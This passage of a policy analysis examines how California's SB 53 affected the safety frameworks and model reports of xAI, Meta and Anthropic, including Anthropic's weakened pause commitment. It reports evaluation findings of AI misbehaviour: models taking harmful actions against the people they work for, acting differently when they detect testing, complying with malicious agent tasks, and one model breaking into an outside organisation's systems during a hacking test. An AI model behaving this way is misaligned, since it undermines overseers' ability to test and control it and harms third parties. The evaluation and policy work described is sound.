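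xAI was on time with the next model. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) appeared on August 12, the date on the original card. When xAI corrected several results five days later, it listed the corrections in a public changelog, which is a clear improvement on its silent deletion a year earlier. The record is less clear for two other models. Grok 4.3 appears in the later cards only as a point of comparison, and Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported the launch of Grok 4.7 on September 21.

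The cards' contents also changed, though not always for the better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers loss of control in some depth. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to check for deception and scheming, and ran an automated audit using scenarios designed to elicit sabotage or other misbehaviour. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK fell to 27%, and it acted against its users less often than Grok 4 had. But when the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice Grok 4's rate. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious tasks such as fraud, it complied 30% of the time, compared with the 14% that AI Lab Watch cited for Grok 4.

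The two later cards include none of those alignment audits. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI instead reported tests of honesty, sycophancy, political or factual bias, and whether the model claims to have finished coding work it never did. The Grok 4.6 card's behaviour section covers only honesty and sycophancy. Both cards omit AgentHarm and any test of harmful manipulation, although xAI had reported a simple manipulation test in April and added manipulation to its framework as a main risk in June. xAI's published tests therefore covered fewer risks even as its framework expanded to cover more. xAI may have run other tests privately.

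Other parts of the cards improved. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 contains more biology and hacking tests than the April card. xAI also gave outside evaluators a version of the model without restrictions, and wrote that the evaluators confirmed its findings on hacking. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous question about biology and chemistry.

But SpaceXAI also wrote in that card that Grok 4.6 scored below the safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and cited the June framework as defining them. The framework gives no numbers for these thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, but readers can't tell what score would have reached xAI's threshold.

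### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the leading AI developers about twice a year. The Winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers evidence up to November 8, 2025, and the Summer edition (2026) covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. SB 53 took effect between those dates, so the two editions allow a useful but rough before-and-after comparison.

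The institute's staff collect public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a survey. They sort the evidence under 35 indicators (37 in the Summer edition) in six domains. Independent experts then grade each company from A to F in the domains they know, against absolute standards, and decide for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then across the six domains. The Winter panel had eight experts and the Summer panel had seven. Six people, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, served on both.

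In the table, each domain column shows the Winter grade followed by the Summer grade. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth zero.

| | Winter overall | Summer overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B, C+ | C+, B- | C+, B- | D, D+ | B-, B | A-, B+ |
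| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | B, C+ | C-, C | C+, C+ | D, D+ | C+, C | B, B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+, C+ | C, C | C+, C | D, D | C-, C- | C, B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D, D+ | D+, D- | D+, C- | F, F | D, D+ | D-, D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D+, F | D, C- | D-, D- | F, F | D, F | C-, D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D, F | D+, C- | F, D- | F, F | D+, D- | D+, D |
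| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D, D- | F, F | D+, D | F, F | D, F | C, D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D, F | D+, D- | F, F | F, F | D, F | C-, D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Summer edition gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables but C+ in its text.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. The change in rank exaggerates the decline, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in the Winter edition. The fall in its score, by 0.52 points or 44%, is more telling.

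Some of that fall may reflect stricter grading or different reviewers. The scores of the three Chinese companies in both editions also fell, by 0.30 points on average, and DeepSeek's fell slightly more than xAI's. If the same drift in grading affected xAI, more than half of its decline might be unrelated to its own behaviour, but four companies are too few to separate the effects of grading and behaviour with any confidence.

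xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time. Its largest drops were in governance and information sharing, where a survey can supply facts that a company doesn't publish, and Meta, which returned the survey for the first time, rose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. But a company that stops answering questions about safety in the year a transparency law takes effect is hardly a good advertisement for the law.

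One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Reviewers also faulted xAI for not defining a decision-maker or oversight body, which in their view made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". On current harms, they criticised Grok's reported mass generation of sexual abuse images of children and its use to undress people in photographs. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

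xAI's later documents respond to some of this, sometimes oddly. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI does report how well its models automate AI research, but as a selling point, with a higher score presented as better and no level at which it would become a concern. The June framework has a firmer rule on releases but still no named decision-maker. Because the evidence closed on June 3, the panel graded neither. Its grades are therefore a fairer test of what xAI did in the first five months of SB 53 than of its later work under the EU Code.

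### Did the law bind xAI?

SB 53 covers xAI, which declared in December that it complies. It is harder to show that the law made the company do anything new. When Newsom signed the bill, xAI already had a framework and had begun to publish model cards, but it lacked a record of publishing them on time and keeping its own promises.

The December additions are the best evidence that SB 53 was binding. They cite the act, use its definitions and appeared two days before it took effect, and nothing else explains them as well. By contrast, the act doesn't require most of what improved in June, such as a condition for halting development. The June framework cites the EU Code directly, so the Code explains most of that improvement. Customers may also have pushed xAI towards more testing. *Grok-4.20 Reasoning*, Microsoft's page for buyers on its Azure cloud service, reports that the company's own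 evaluations found the model less safe than others it had tested and offered there.

The law may have led xAI to publish its model cards sooner without ensuring that it complied. The gap between a model's release and its card shrank from more than a month for Grok 4 to six days for Grok 4.5 and none for Grok 4.6. If the Grok 4.5 delay was a violation, the card was public before anyone could have brought a case, and the possible fine gave xAI little reason to hold back a flagship model for a week.

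The law may have led xAI to publish documents without making its conduct safer. The index supports this interpretation, as do xAI's reduced testing for loss of control and its appeal to thresholds that nobody outside the company can see. None of the 2026 cards describes a release that xAI delayed or cancelled because of a risk it found.

The other reading is that companies change their documents before their practices, and that it is too early to expect more. AI Lab Watch wrote in 2025 that xAI had too few safety staff to carry out more than trivial safety measures. Such a company can rewrite a policy in weeks, but it needs longer to hire people, build tests and give someone the authority to stop a release. The evidence behind the Summer index covers only the law's first five months. The Grok 4.6 card, which came later, was published on time, openly corrected and partly checked by outsiders.

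If the documents were a first step, as the second reading holds, the published tests should have expanded to match them. They did for biology and hacking, but for loss of control and manipulation, xAI published less in August than in April. A shortage of time could explain slow progress, but it can't fully explain that decline. So far the evidence favours the first reading on those two risks and leaves the question open on the others.

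In its June framework, xAI promised to document the results of its risk assessments and to release a model only if the results were acceptable. SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, so California's attorney general could demand the assessment behind Grok 4.6. If xAI never made one, it broke the law, however vague its tiers are. If xAI did make one, the state would learn which thresholds the company used and who approved the release.

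## Meta before and after the law

Meta's framework had scored only slightly higher than xAI's in SaferAI's assessment, and SB 53 applied to both companies from the same date. But between April 2025 and April 2026, Meta went from publishing a few paragraphs about severe risks to publishing a report of more than 150 pages. If the law caused that change, Meta is the best evidence that laws like SB 53 improve laggards.

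### Llama 4, April 2025

Meta released its Llama 4 models as open weights, so anyone could download, run and alter them. Users can train the safeguards out of such a model, and the developer can't recall the copies. The model card had a short section on critical risks. Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons risks, but it gave no scores or conclusion. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic hacking, again without giving scores.

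Meta had published its first safety framework two months earlier and tied it to the commitments it had signed in Seoul in 2024. The framework applied only to future models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a model that trailed its competitors could fall outside it. It covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Meta did not commit to publishing a safety report with each model.

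### The 2026 framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that document on April 7, 2026. It added loss of control as a third area of risk, focusing on whether a model could defeat testing before release or monitoring afterwards. Meta first checks whether a model has the basic abilities needed to do this, such as completing a hidden side task without doing the main task noticeably worse. If the model has these abilities, Meta runs harder and more realistic tests.

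Meta also now rates a model "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Previously, the main test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" one. The change should put more models in the high category. But Meta also made the consequences of its ratings milder, replacing "Stop" and "Do not release" with instructions to proceed once safeguards reduce the risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk now decides on each release, whereas xAI still has not named anyone to make that decision.

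The framework includes some numeric limits, though Meta calls them illustrative. On BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, a model above the lowest risk level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when users try to trick it. For loss of control, a model should be honest at least 40% of the time on MASK and take harmful actions at most 50% of the time on Agentic Misalignment, a test that gives a model a motive to act against the people it works for.

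The loss-of-control limits are very lenient. Meta's MASK limit allows dishonesty in up to 60% of cases, which is laxer than xAI's old limit. Muse Spark, which Meta released the day after publishing the framework, took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Like xAI with Grok 4, Meta had set a limit just above the score of a model it wanted to release.

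### The Muse Spark report

Muse Spark powers Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Meta kept the weights private and at first gave outside developers no access. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers all three areas of risk and rates the model "high" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.

Meta based that rating partly on laboratory troubleshooting, where Muse Spark scored well above human experts, and partly on tests of the practical obstacles an attacker would face. The model scored 67% on obstacles to chemical attacks, 50% on biological ones and 92% on carrying out an attack. An unnamed open-weight model did slightly better on the biological tests and equally well on carrying out an attack. Meta rated Muse Spark high even though it could have argued that the model added little to what attackers already had.

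Meta responded with several layers of protection: refusals by the model, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour. The protected model refused 98% of BioTIER questions. Meta then rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and approved the release. Outsiders can compare the refusal rates with those of other models, but they can't judge the monitoring, because Meta withheld the details to keep attackers from exploiting them. Meta also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapons.

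Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. On a benchmark of hacking-competition challenges, the model solved 65%, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%.

Meta's report includes some unflattering results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested for dangerous capabilities. Meta also reported that Muse Spark complied with 26% of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

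The report is dated April 28, twenty days after the release. Meta's launch-day summary, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), did not mention the high rating. If SB 53 covered the model and Meta had not disclosed the required information elsewhere, Meta missed the act's deadline by longer than xAI did with Grok 4.5. Meta's own framework sets a looser deadline than the act, since Meta promises a report only "in a timely manner".

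### What the act required

The table compares the two releases and shows which of the new disclosures SB 53 requires.

| | Llama 4 | Muse Spark | Required by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Absent from the framework | Covered in the framework and the report | Yes; the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control |
| Results of tests for severe risks | No scores | Detailed scores, often beside those of rival models | Only a summary |
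| Outside evaluators | Little detail | Results from Apollo, including an unfavourable one | The extent of their involvement |
| Who approves releases | Nobody named | Two named posts | A description of governance, but no named posts |
| Risk from internal use | No commitment to report it | Summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | Yes, on a regular schedule |
| Intended behaviour of the model | No commitment in the framework | A promise to publish a specification and test models against it | No |
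| Sycophancy, privacy and personality | Outside the framework | Tested and reported | No |

Most of what makes the report useful to outside researchers goes beyond what the act requires. Meta could probably have written a compliant transparency report in a few pages.

Meta may have done less than SB 53 requires on a few points. The act counts help with radiological and nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, but Meta left both for further research, arguing that a lack of materials limits attackers more than a lack of knowledge. Meta also wrote in April that it was still developing its procedure for anonymous reports about catastrophic risk, a channel the act had required since January. It already had a general whistleblower policy, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta had undermined such protections by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

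### Later Muse releases

Meta has kept publishing safety documents, though not always a full report at launch.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Safety or evaluation document |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Full report dated April 28 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | Full report dated the same day |
| Muse Wonder | October 12 | Model card; full report promised "soon" |
| Muse Ember | November 9 | Evaluation report linked from the launch post |

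Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), a shorter document from June, covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. Meta reran the tests it considered most relevant and carried over the high rating for chemical and biological weapons.

Meta's July report, *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), showed the most progress. Meta wrote that it could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking before safeguards were applied. The model's rate of harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test had fallen from 47.7% to 1.1%.

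Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a hacking test. According to US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's letter to Mark Zuckerberg (2026), Meta's testing partner had failed to block the model's access to the internet. Thorough documents and good scores had not ensured a secure test. Meta says in its framework that it will promptly update a model's report after a "major incident", so its response to the break-in will also show whether it keeps its new promises.

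Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models yet. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reported that the model card covered all three risk areas and that Meta again could not rule out a high rating for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta released the model card first and the full report later. A model card can satisfy SB 53, but this was a step back from July. A month later, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) linked to an evaluation report for Muse Ember on the day the model launched.

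### Did the law cause the change?

Meta doesn't credit the law. In its launch-day summary, it attributed the new approach to Muse Spark's greater capability, and its framework mentions no statute. This is weak evidence that the law had no influence, because Tran reported that Meta had lobbied against SB 53, and a company has little reason to credit a law it opposed.

The framework's wording is better evidence. One of Meta's two criteria for a frontier model is 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the act does. Its whistleblower section refers to a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the act's phrase. A passage about drones and robots describes systems with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase also found in the act's definition of catastrophic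 risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill quotes. Meta also promises to justify changes to the framework and to send authorities summaries of risk from internal use. These parallels make it very likely that someone drafting the framework had SB 53 at hand.

The timing fits less well. Anthropic and xAI both published compliance frameworks before the act took effect, but Meta's change log lists no revision between February 2025 and April 2026. Meta may have been late, or it may have relied on other documents.

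Meta may also not yet have been a frontier developer under the act. Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the act's threshold. Meta said it treated Muse Spark as a frontier model because of its capabilities, but that reason doesn't establish whether the model crossed the threshold. If it didn't, Meta had no legal duty to write the report.

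Meta's new team is one of several other plausible explanations. Muse Spark was the company's first new model since it reorganised its AI labs. *Life After Llama* says the reorganisation followed allegations that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Those allegations gave Meta good reason to show its testing in detail. Fortune (2026) reported that the team had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems, so its work began before Newsom signed SB 53. Summer Yue and Nathaniel Li, whom Meta lists as contacts for the Muse reports, had earlier helped create WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that the reports use. Researchers who build such tests are likely to run them and publish the results.

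Another is that Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, so a developer that finds a serious risk may have to cancel the release. With a private model, it can add filters and monitoring and release the model anyway, so it has much less to lose by reporting a high rating. Meta hasn't abandoned open release, though. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists a Muse model from August under an open licence.

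Meta attributes the change to its models' greater capability, which probably explains some of it. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%. But in the 2025 paper that introduced the test, Götting and colleagues found that expert virologists averaged about 22%, so Llama 4 was already capable enough to deserve a fuller report. Grok 4.6 also scored highly on practical virology, yet xAI's cards did not grow fuller, which suggests that capability alone does not lead developers to disclose more.

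Pressure from customers explains little of the April report, because outside developers couldn't yet build on Muse Spark. It may have mattered more in July, when Meta began offering them access and published its report on time. Pressure from rivals is a more plausible explanation for the April report, which compared Muse Spark with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google throughout. These comparisons suggest that Meta wanted to be seen as those companies' equal in safety as well as capability.

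European law is a further complication because the EU's AI Act applies to Meta even though the company refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the Dublin research group AIAL, reviewed the public summary of the model's training data that EU law requires from Meta. The Future of Life Institute also linked the fuller frameworks of Meta and other developers to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU.

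SB 53 most likely shaped the framework, while the new team and its ambitions better explain the report. A company writing mainly to comply with the act would have published a short report on time, but Meta's was very long and apparently late.

Stronger evidence could come from drafts and emails showing who asked for each addition, which California's attorney general could demand in an investigation. If Meta tests models below the act's threshold as thoroughly as those above it, the law is probably not its main reason for testing. It would be a harsher test if Congress overrode state AI laws. If Meta then stopped reporting on internal use but kept publishing test results, that would support the distinction between framework and report. An open-weight release of a model as capable as Muse Wonder would show whether Meta is equally frank when it can't easily fix the problems it finds.

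### Meta and xAI under the same law

Meta published far more about loss of control than it had for Llama 4, while xAI cut back its published tests. Their grades in the AI Safety Index moved in opposite directions. Both companies faced the same law, so the law alone can't explain either outcome.

The act could still have affected both companies, and its influence is most likely to show in what they did alike. Both borrowed its language, committed to assessing risks from internal use, and added anonymous reporting by employees to their frameworks. These are real additions, though outsiders can't easily check them.

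The companies differed most in how much testing they ran and published, and SB 53 sets no minimum for either. Meta had a safety team that could produce a long report. xAI apparently did not, and the act doesn't require developers to have such a team.

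## Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

xAI and Meta had ground to make up when SB 53 took effect. The law's supporters also expected it to keep leaders from backsliding, and Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest in SaferAI's assessment, soon put that claim to the test. On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. It dropped what many readers had understood as a promise to stop training or releasing models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough.

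### Two documents

Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53 when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over AI. It sorts models into tiers for each kind of risk. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow this framework.

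The older Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, instead of using SB 53's definition. It leaves the act's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks".

One sensible reason for this split is that a company can set itself harder goals in a document when it can't be fined for missing them. But the split also left Anthropic's most demanding promises outside the part of the law that requires developers to do what they promise.

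### How the pause commitment weakened

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that sentence. Under the new wording, if a model needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, and they weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, and that account described the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards as intact.

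Much of the commitment survived. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. As Zhu's extracts show, it also included a specific promise to pause training a model if its capabilities were approaching those of a model Anthropic couldn't yet secure.

The promise always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

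Version 3.0 removed the general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but can't yet make an equally strong argument itself.

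Suppose instead that three developers are within a few months of each other and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and will add to them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

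### The rest of the rewrite

The table sets out the main changes and asks of each whether SB 53 could have prevented it.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Could SB 53 have prevented the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A general commitment, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay only in the two situations above | No; the act doesn't require conditions for pausing |
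| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In force for relevant models since May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do | No change to prevent |
| Protection of model weights from theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry | No; the act requires a description of security but sets no level |
| Automated AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, and no promise of such a case | No; developers choose their own thresholds |
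| Kinds of risk | Included radiological and nuclear weapons | Both dropped; sabotage by AI added | Not in the voluntary policy, but the legal framework still covers both |
| Risk Reports | One forerunner, in May 2025 | Public reports every three to six months | An addition; the act requires less |
| Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that don't bind the company | An addition; the act requires nothing similar |

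Anthropic kept substantial safeguards. ASL-3 includes classifiers that block dangerous requests about weapons, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and controls against the theft of model weights. Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least this strong, but it no longer promises stronger ones later. In particular, it now recommends that everyone adopt what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, which protects against theft by states, but it doesn't promise to do so on its own.

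Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research at an awkward time. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". In Anthropic's favour, it had already volunteered to publish a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 the same day. Its Risk Reports may continue some of that analysis.

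Risk Reports are the most valuable addition. In each one, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its public models and some models it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the report. Williams and Freund note that the contents resemble the risk summaries that SB 53 lets companies send to the state in confidence. Anthropic has therefore promised to publish much of what the law allows it to keep private.

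Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Roadmap has no outside check, so Anthropic both sets the goals and grades its own progress. The goals include unconventional security research and central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. By April 2, Anthropic reported that it had launched the security projects and finished an internal study of its data retention.

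Zhu counted 86 substantive changes in version 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic's announcement didn't clearly identify 58 of the changes, and it didn't mention 27 of those even in general terms. One of the 27 ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The count gives a minor clause the same weight as a major new report, so it probably makes the rewrite look more one-sided than it was. Zhu also used Anthropic's own language models for much of the coding of the changes.

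### What the law could and couldn't hold in place

Even if Anthropic had moved the pause commitment into the legal framework, it could have withdrawn the commitment by publishing its reasons. Its February announcement gave reasons at length on the day of the change.

This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in December that companies could no longer quietly abandon transparency practices such as publishing frameworks and system cards, which Anthropic still follows. Anthropic was also open about its retreat from pausing, but by choice, since the act's rule on amendments doesn't cover a voluntary policy.

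SB 53 may have preserved something less prominent, Anthropic's coverage of radiological and nuclear risks. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was listing on its website the risks that each document covers. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The legal framework also covers hacking, manipulation, and radiological and nuclear weapons. The comparison is unusually direct because the same company wrote both documents in the same period, one under a legal duty and one without. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy but kept them in the legal framework, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include them.

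That might be a case of the law binding a leader, or Anthropic may have felt free to cut those risks from one document because the other covered them. Version 3.0 gives no reason for the cut, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it has in mind.

The promises on security audits moved the other way, from the voluntary policy into the legal one. The old text described plans for independent checks of Anthropic's threat models, audits of a sample of its controls, and tests by renowned outside experts. The closest passage in the legal framework, which Zhu quotes, describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic is now legally required to do what it wrote, but the new wording is much vaguer. This corresponds to Alder adopting Birch's wording in the earlier example of two developers.

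SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic's new Risk Reports, but its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk should apply to them. Anthropic could stop publishing the reports without breaking the law, but it would risk breaking it by publishing one it knew to be false.

### Later changes to both documents

By July, Anthropic had revised the voluntary policy four more times and the legal framework three times. The dates and contents in the right-hand column come from a changelog that Zhu reproduces.

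| 2026 | Voluntary policy | Legal framework |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | 3.0: complete rewrite | |
| March 2 | | 1.1: new tiers for all four categories of risk; first tiers for harmful manipulation |
| April 2 | 3.1: clearer threshold for automated research; Anthropic may pause in other cases too | |
| April 29 | 3.2: the Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| May 26 | 3.3: new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | |
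| June 8 | | 1.2: new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons |
| July 8 | 3.4: narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports | |
| July 24 | | 2: threshold for automated research aligned with version 3.4 |

Anthropic's legal framework has followed its voluntary policy, whereas it should have stayed the same if codification kept leaders from changing their practices. The June revision changed the same two thresholds that Anthropic had just changed in the voluntary policy, and in the July entry, Anthropic states explicitly that it changed the threshold to match version 3.4.

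The July change matters because it makes the threshold harder to reach. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it by the same amount, overall progress would stay constant and the threshold would remain uncrossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which this situation would not be. That is reasonable, but it means that AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

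Outsiders can't judge the earlier changes to the framework that the law governs. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the first three versions from the site that hosts it, leaving only one-line descriptions such as "better align with our evolving threat models". The voluntary policy's history is easier to check, because Anthropic keeps every version online, often with a marked-up copy showing each edit. Anthropic also maintains an archive of past Roadmap goals (Anthropic, 2026).

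Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each commitment they change and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Version 3.1 shows why this might help. Anthropic described its changes as mostly clarifications. Zhu traced 61 commitments through the revision and found that four had become weaker, one was new and the rest were unchanged. The marked-up copy showed all five changes, but the written summaries omitted or unclearly described two.

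The later versions did not restore the pause commitment. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its formal promises don't cover, which indicates its intentions but doesn't commit it to anything. Version 3.2 improved the policy by letting the Trust demand an outside review that management might prefer to avoid. Version 3.4 partly weakened another check. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the unredacted Risk Reports, so any of them could object if the public version omitted something important. Anthropic now promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest.

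### Anthropic's reasons and the response

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

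Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave practical reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer confidently claim they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because newer models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had not done so. Finally, some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its top level of security, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

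Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards. A company that can report a high risk and still go ahead has less reason to understate it.

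They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking it would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have been a powerful warning to governments. A report that finds high risk but justifies a release is unlikely to have either effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

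Some critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. They think Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was firm despite its exception, and that its new promises therefore deserve less trust. The complaint predates SB 53. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, which concerned ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. Anthropic had recorded two months earlier that it would no longer define tests for each level before building models at the level below, but this was in its changelog, where few readers were likely to find it.

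The critics' concern about trust is reasonable, especially because the old policy's exception already allowed Anthropic to respond if a careless rival forced it to. Keeping the commitment until that happened would have had little downside, apart from the incentive to understate risk that Williams and Freund describe. Whether the rewrite was justified depends largely on how strong that incentive was, which only people inside the company can know.

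### Pause pledges at other companies

The Summer edition of the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause, in some cases with clauses tied to rivals' conduct. The passages Zhu quotes or summarises from the companies' frameworks show that these changes differ in kind.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system in one of OpenAI's top two danger categories without comparable protections. It openly listed this change, but not its weakening of an earlier promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing.

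Google DeepMind added its provision on weighing risk against competitors' models on September 22, 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The provision did not remove an explicit promise to stop. The same revision changed a commitment to update safety cases, the company's written arguments that a model is safe, to a statement that the company "may" update them. Zhu judged that the company's announcement did not clearly identify any of the revision's 17 weakenings.

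Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule for high-risk models after the law took effect and disclosed the change in its changelog. The new pledge is weaker, but it still requires Meta to have strong evidence that the safeguards will withstand attack.

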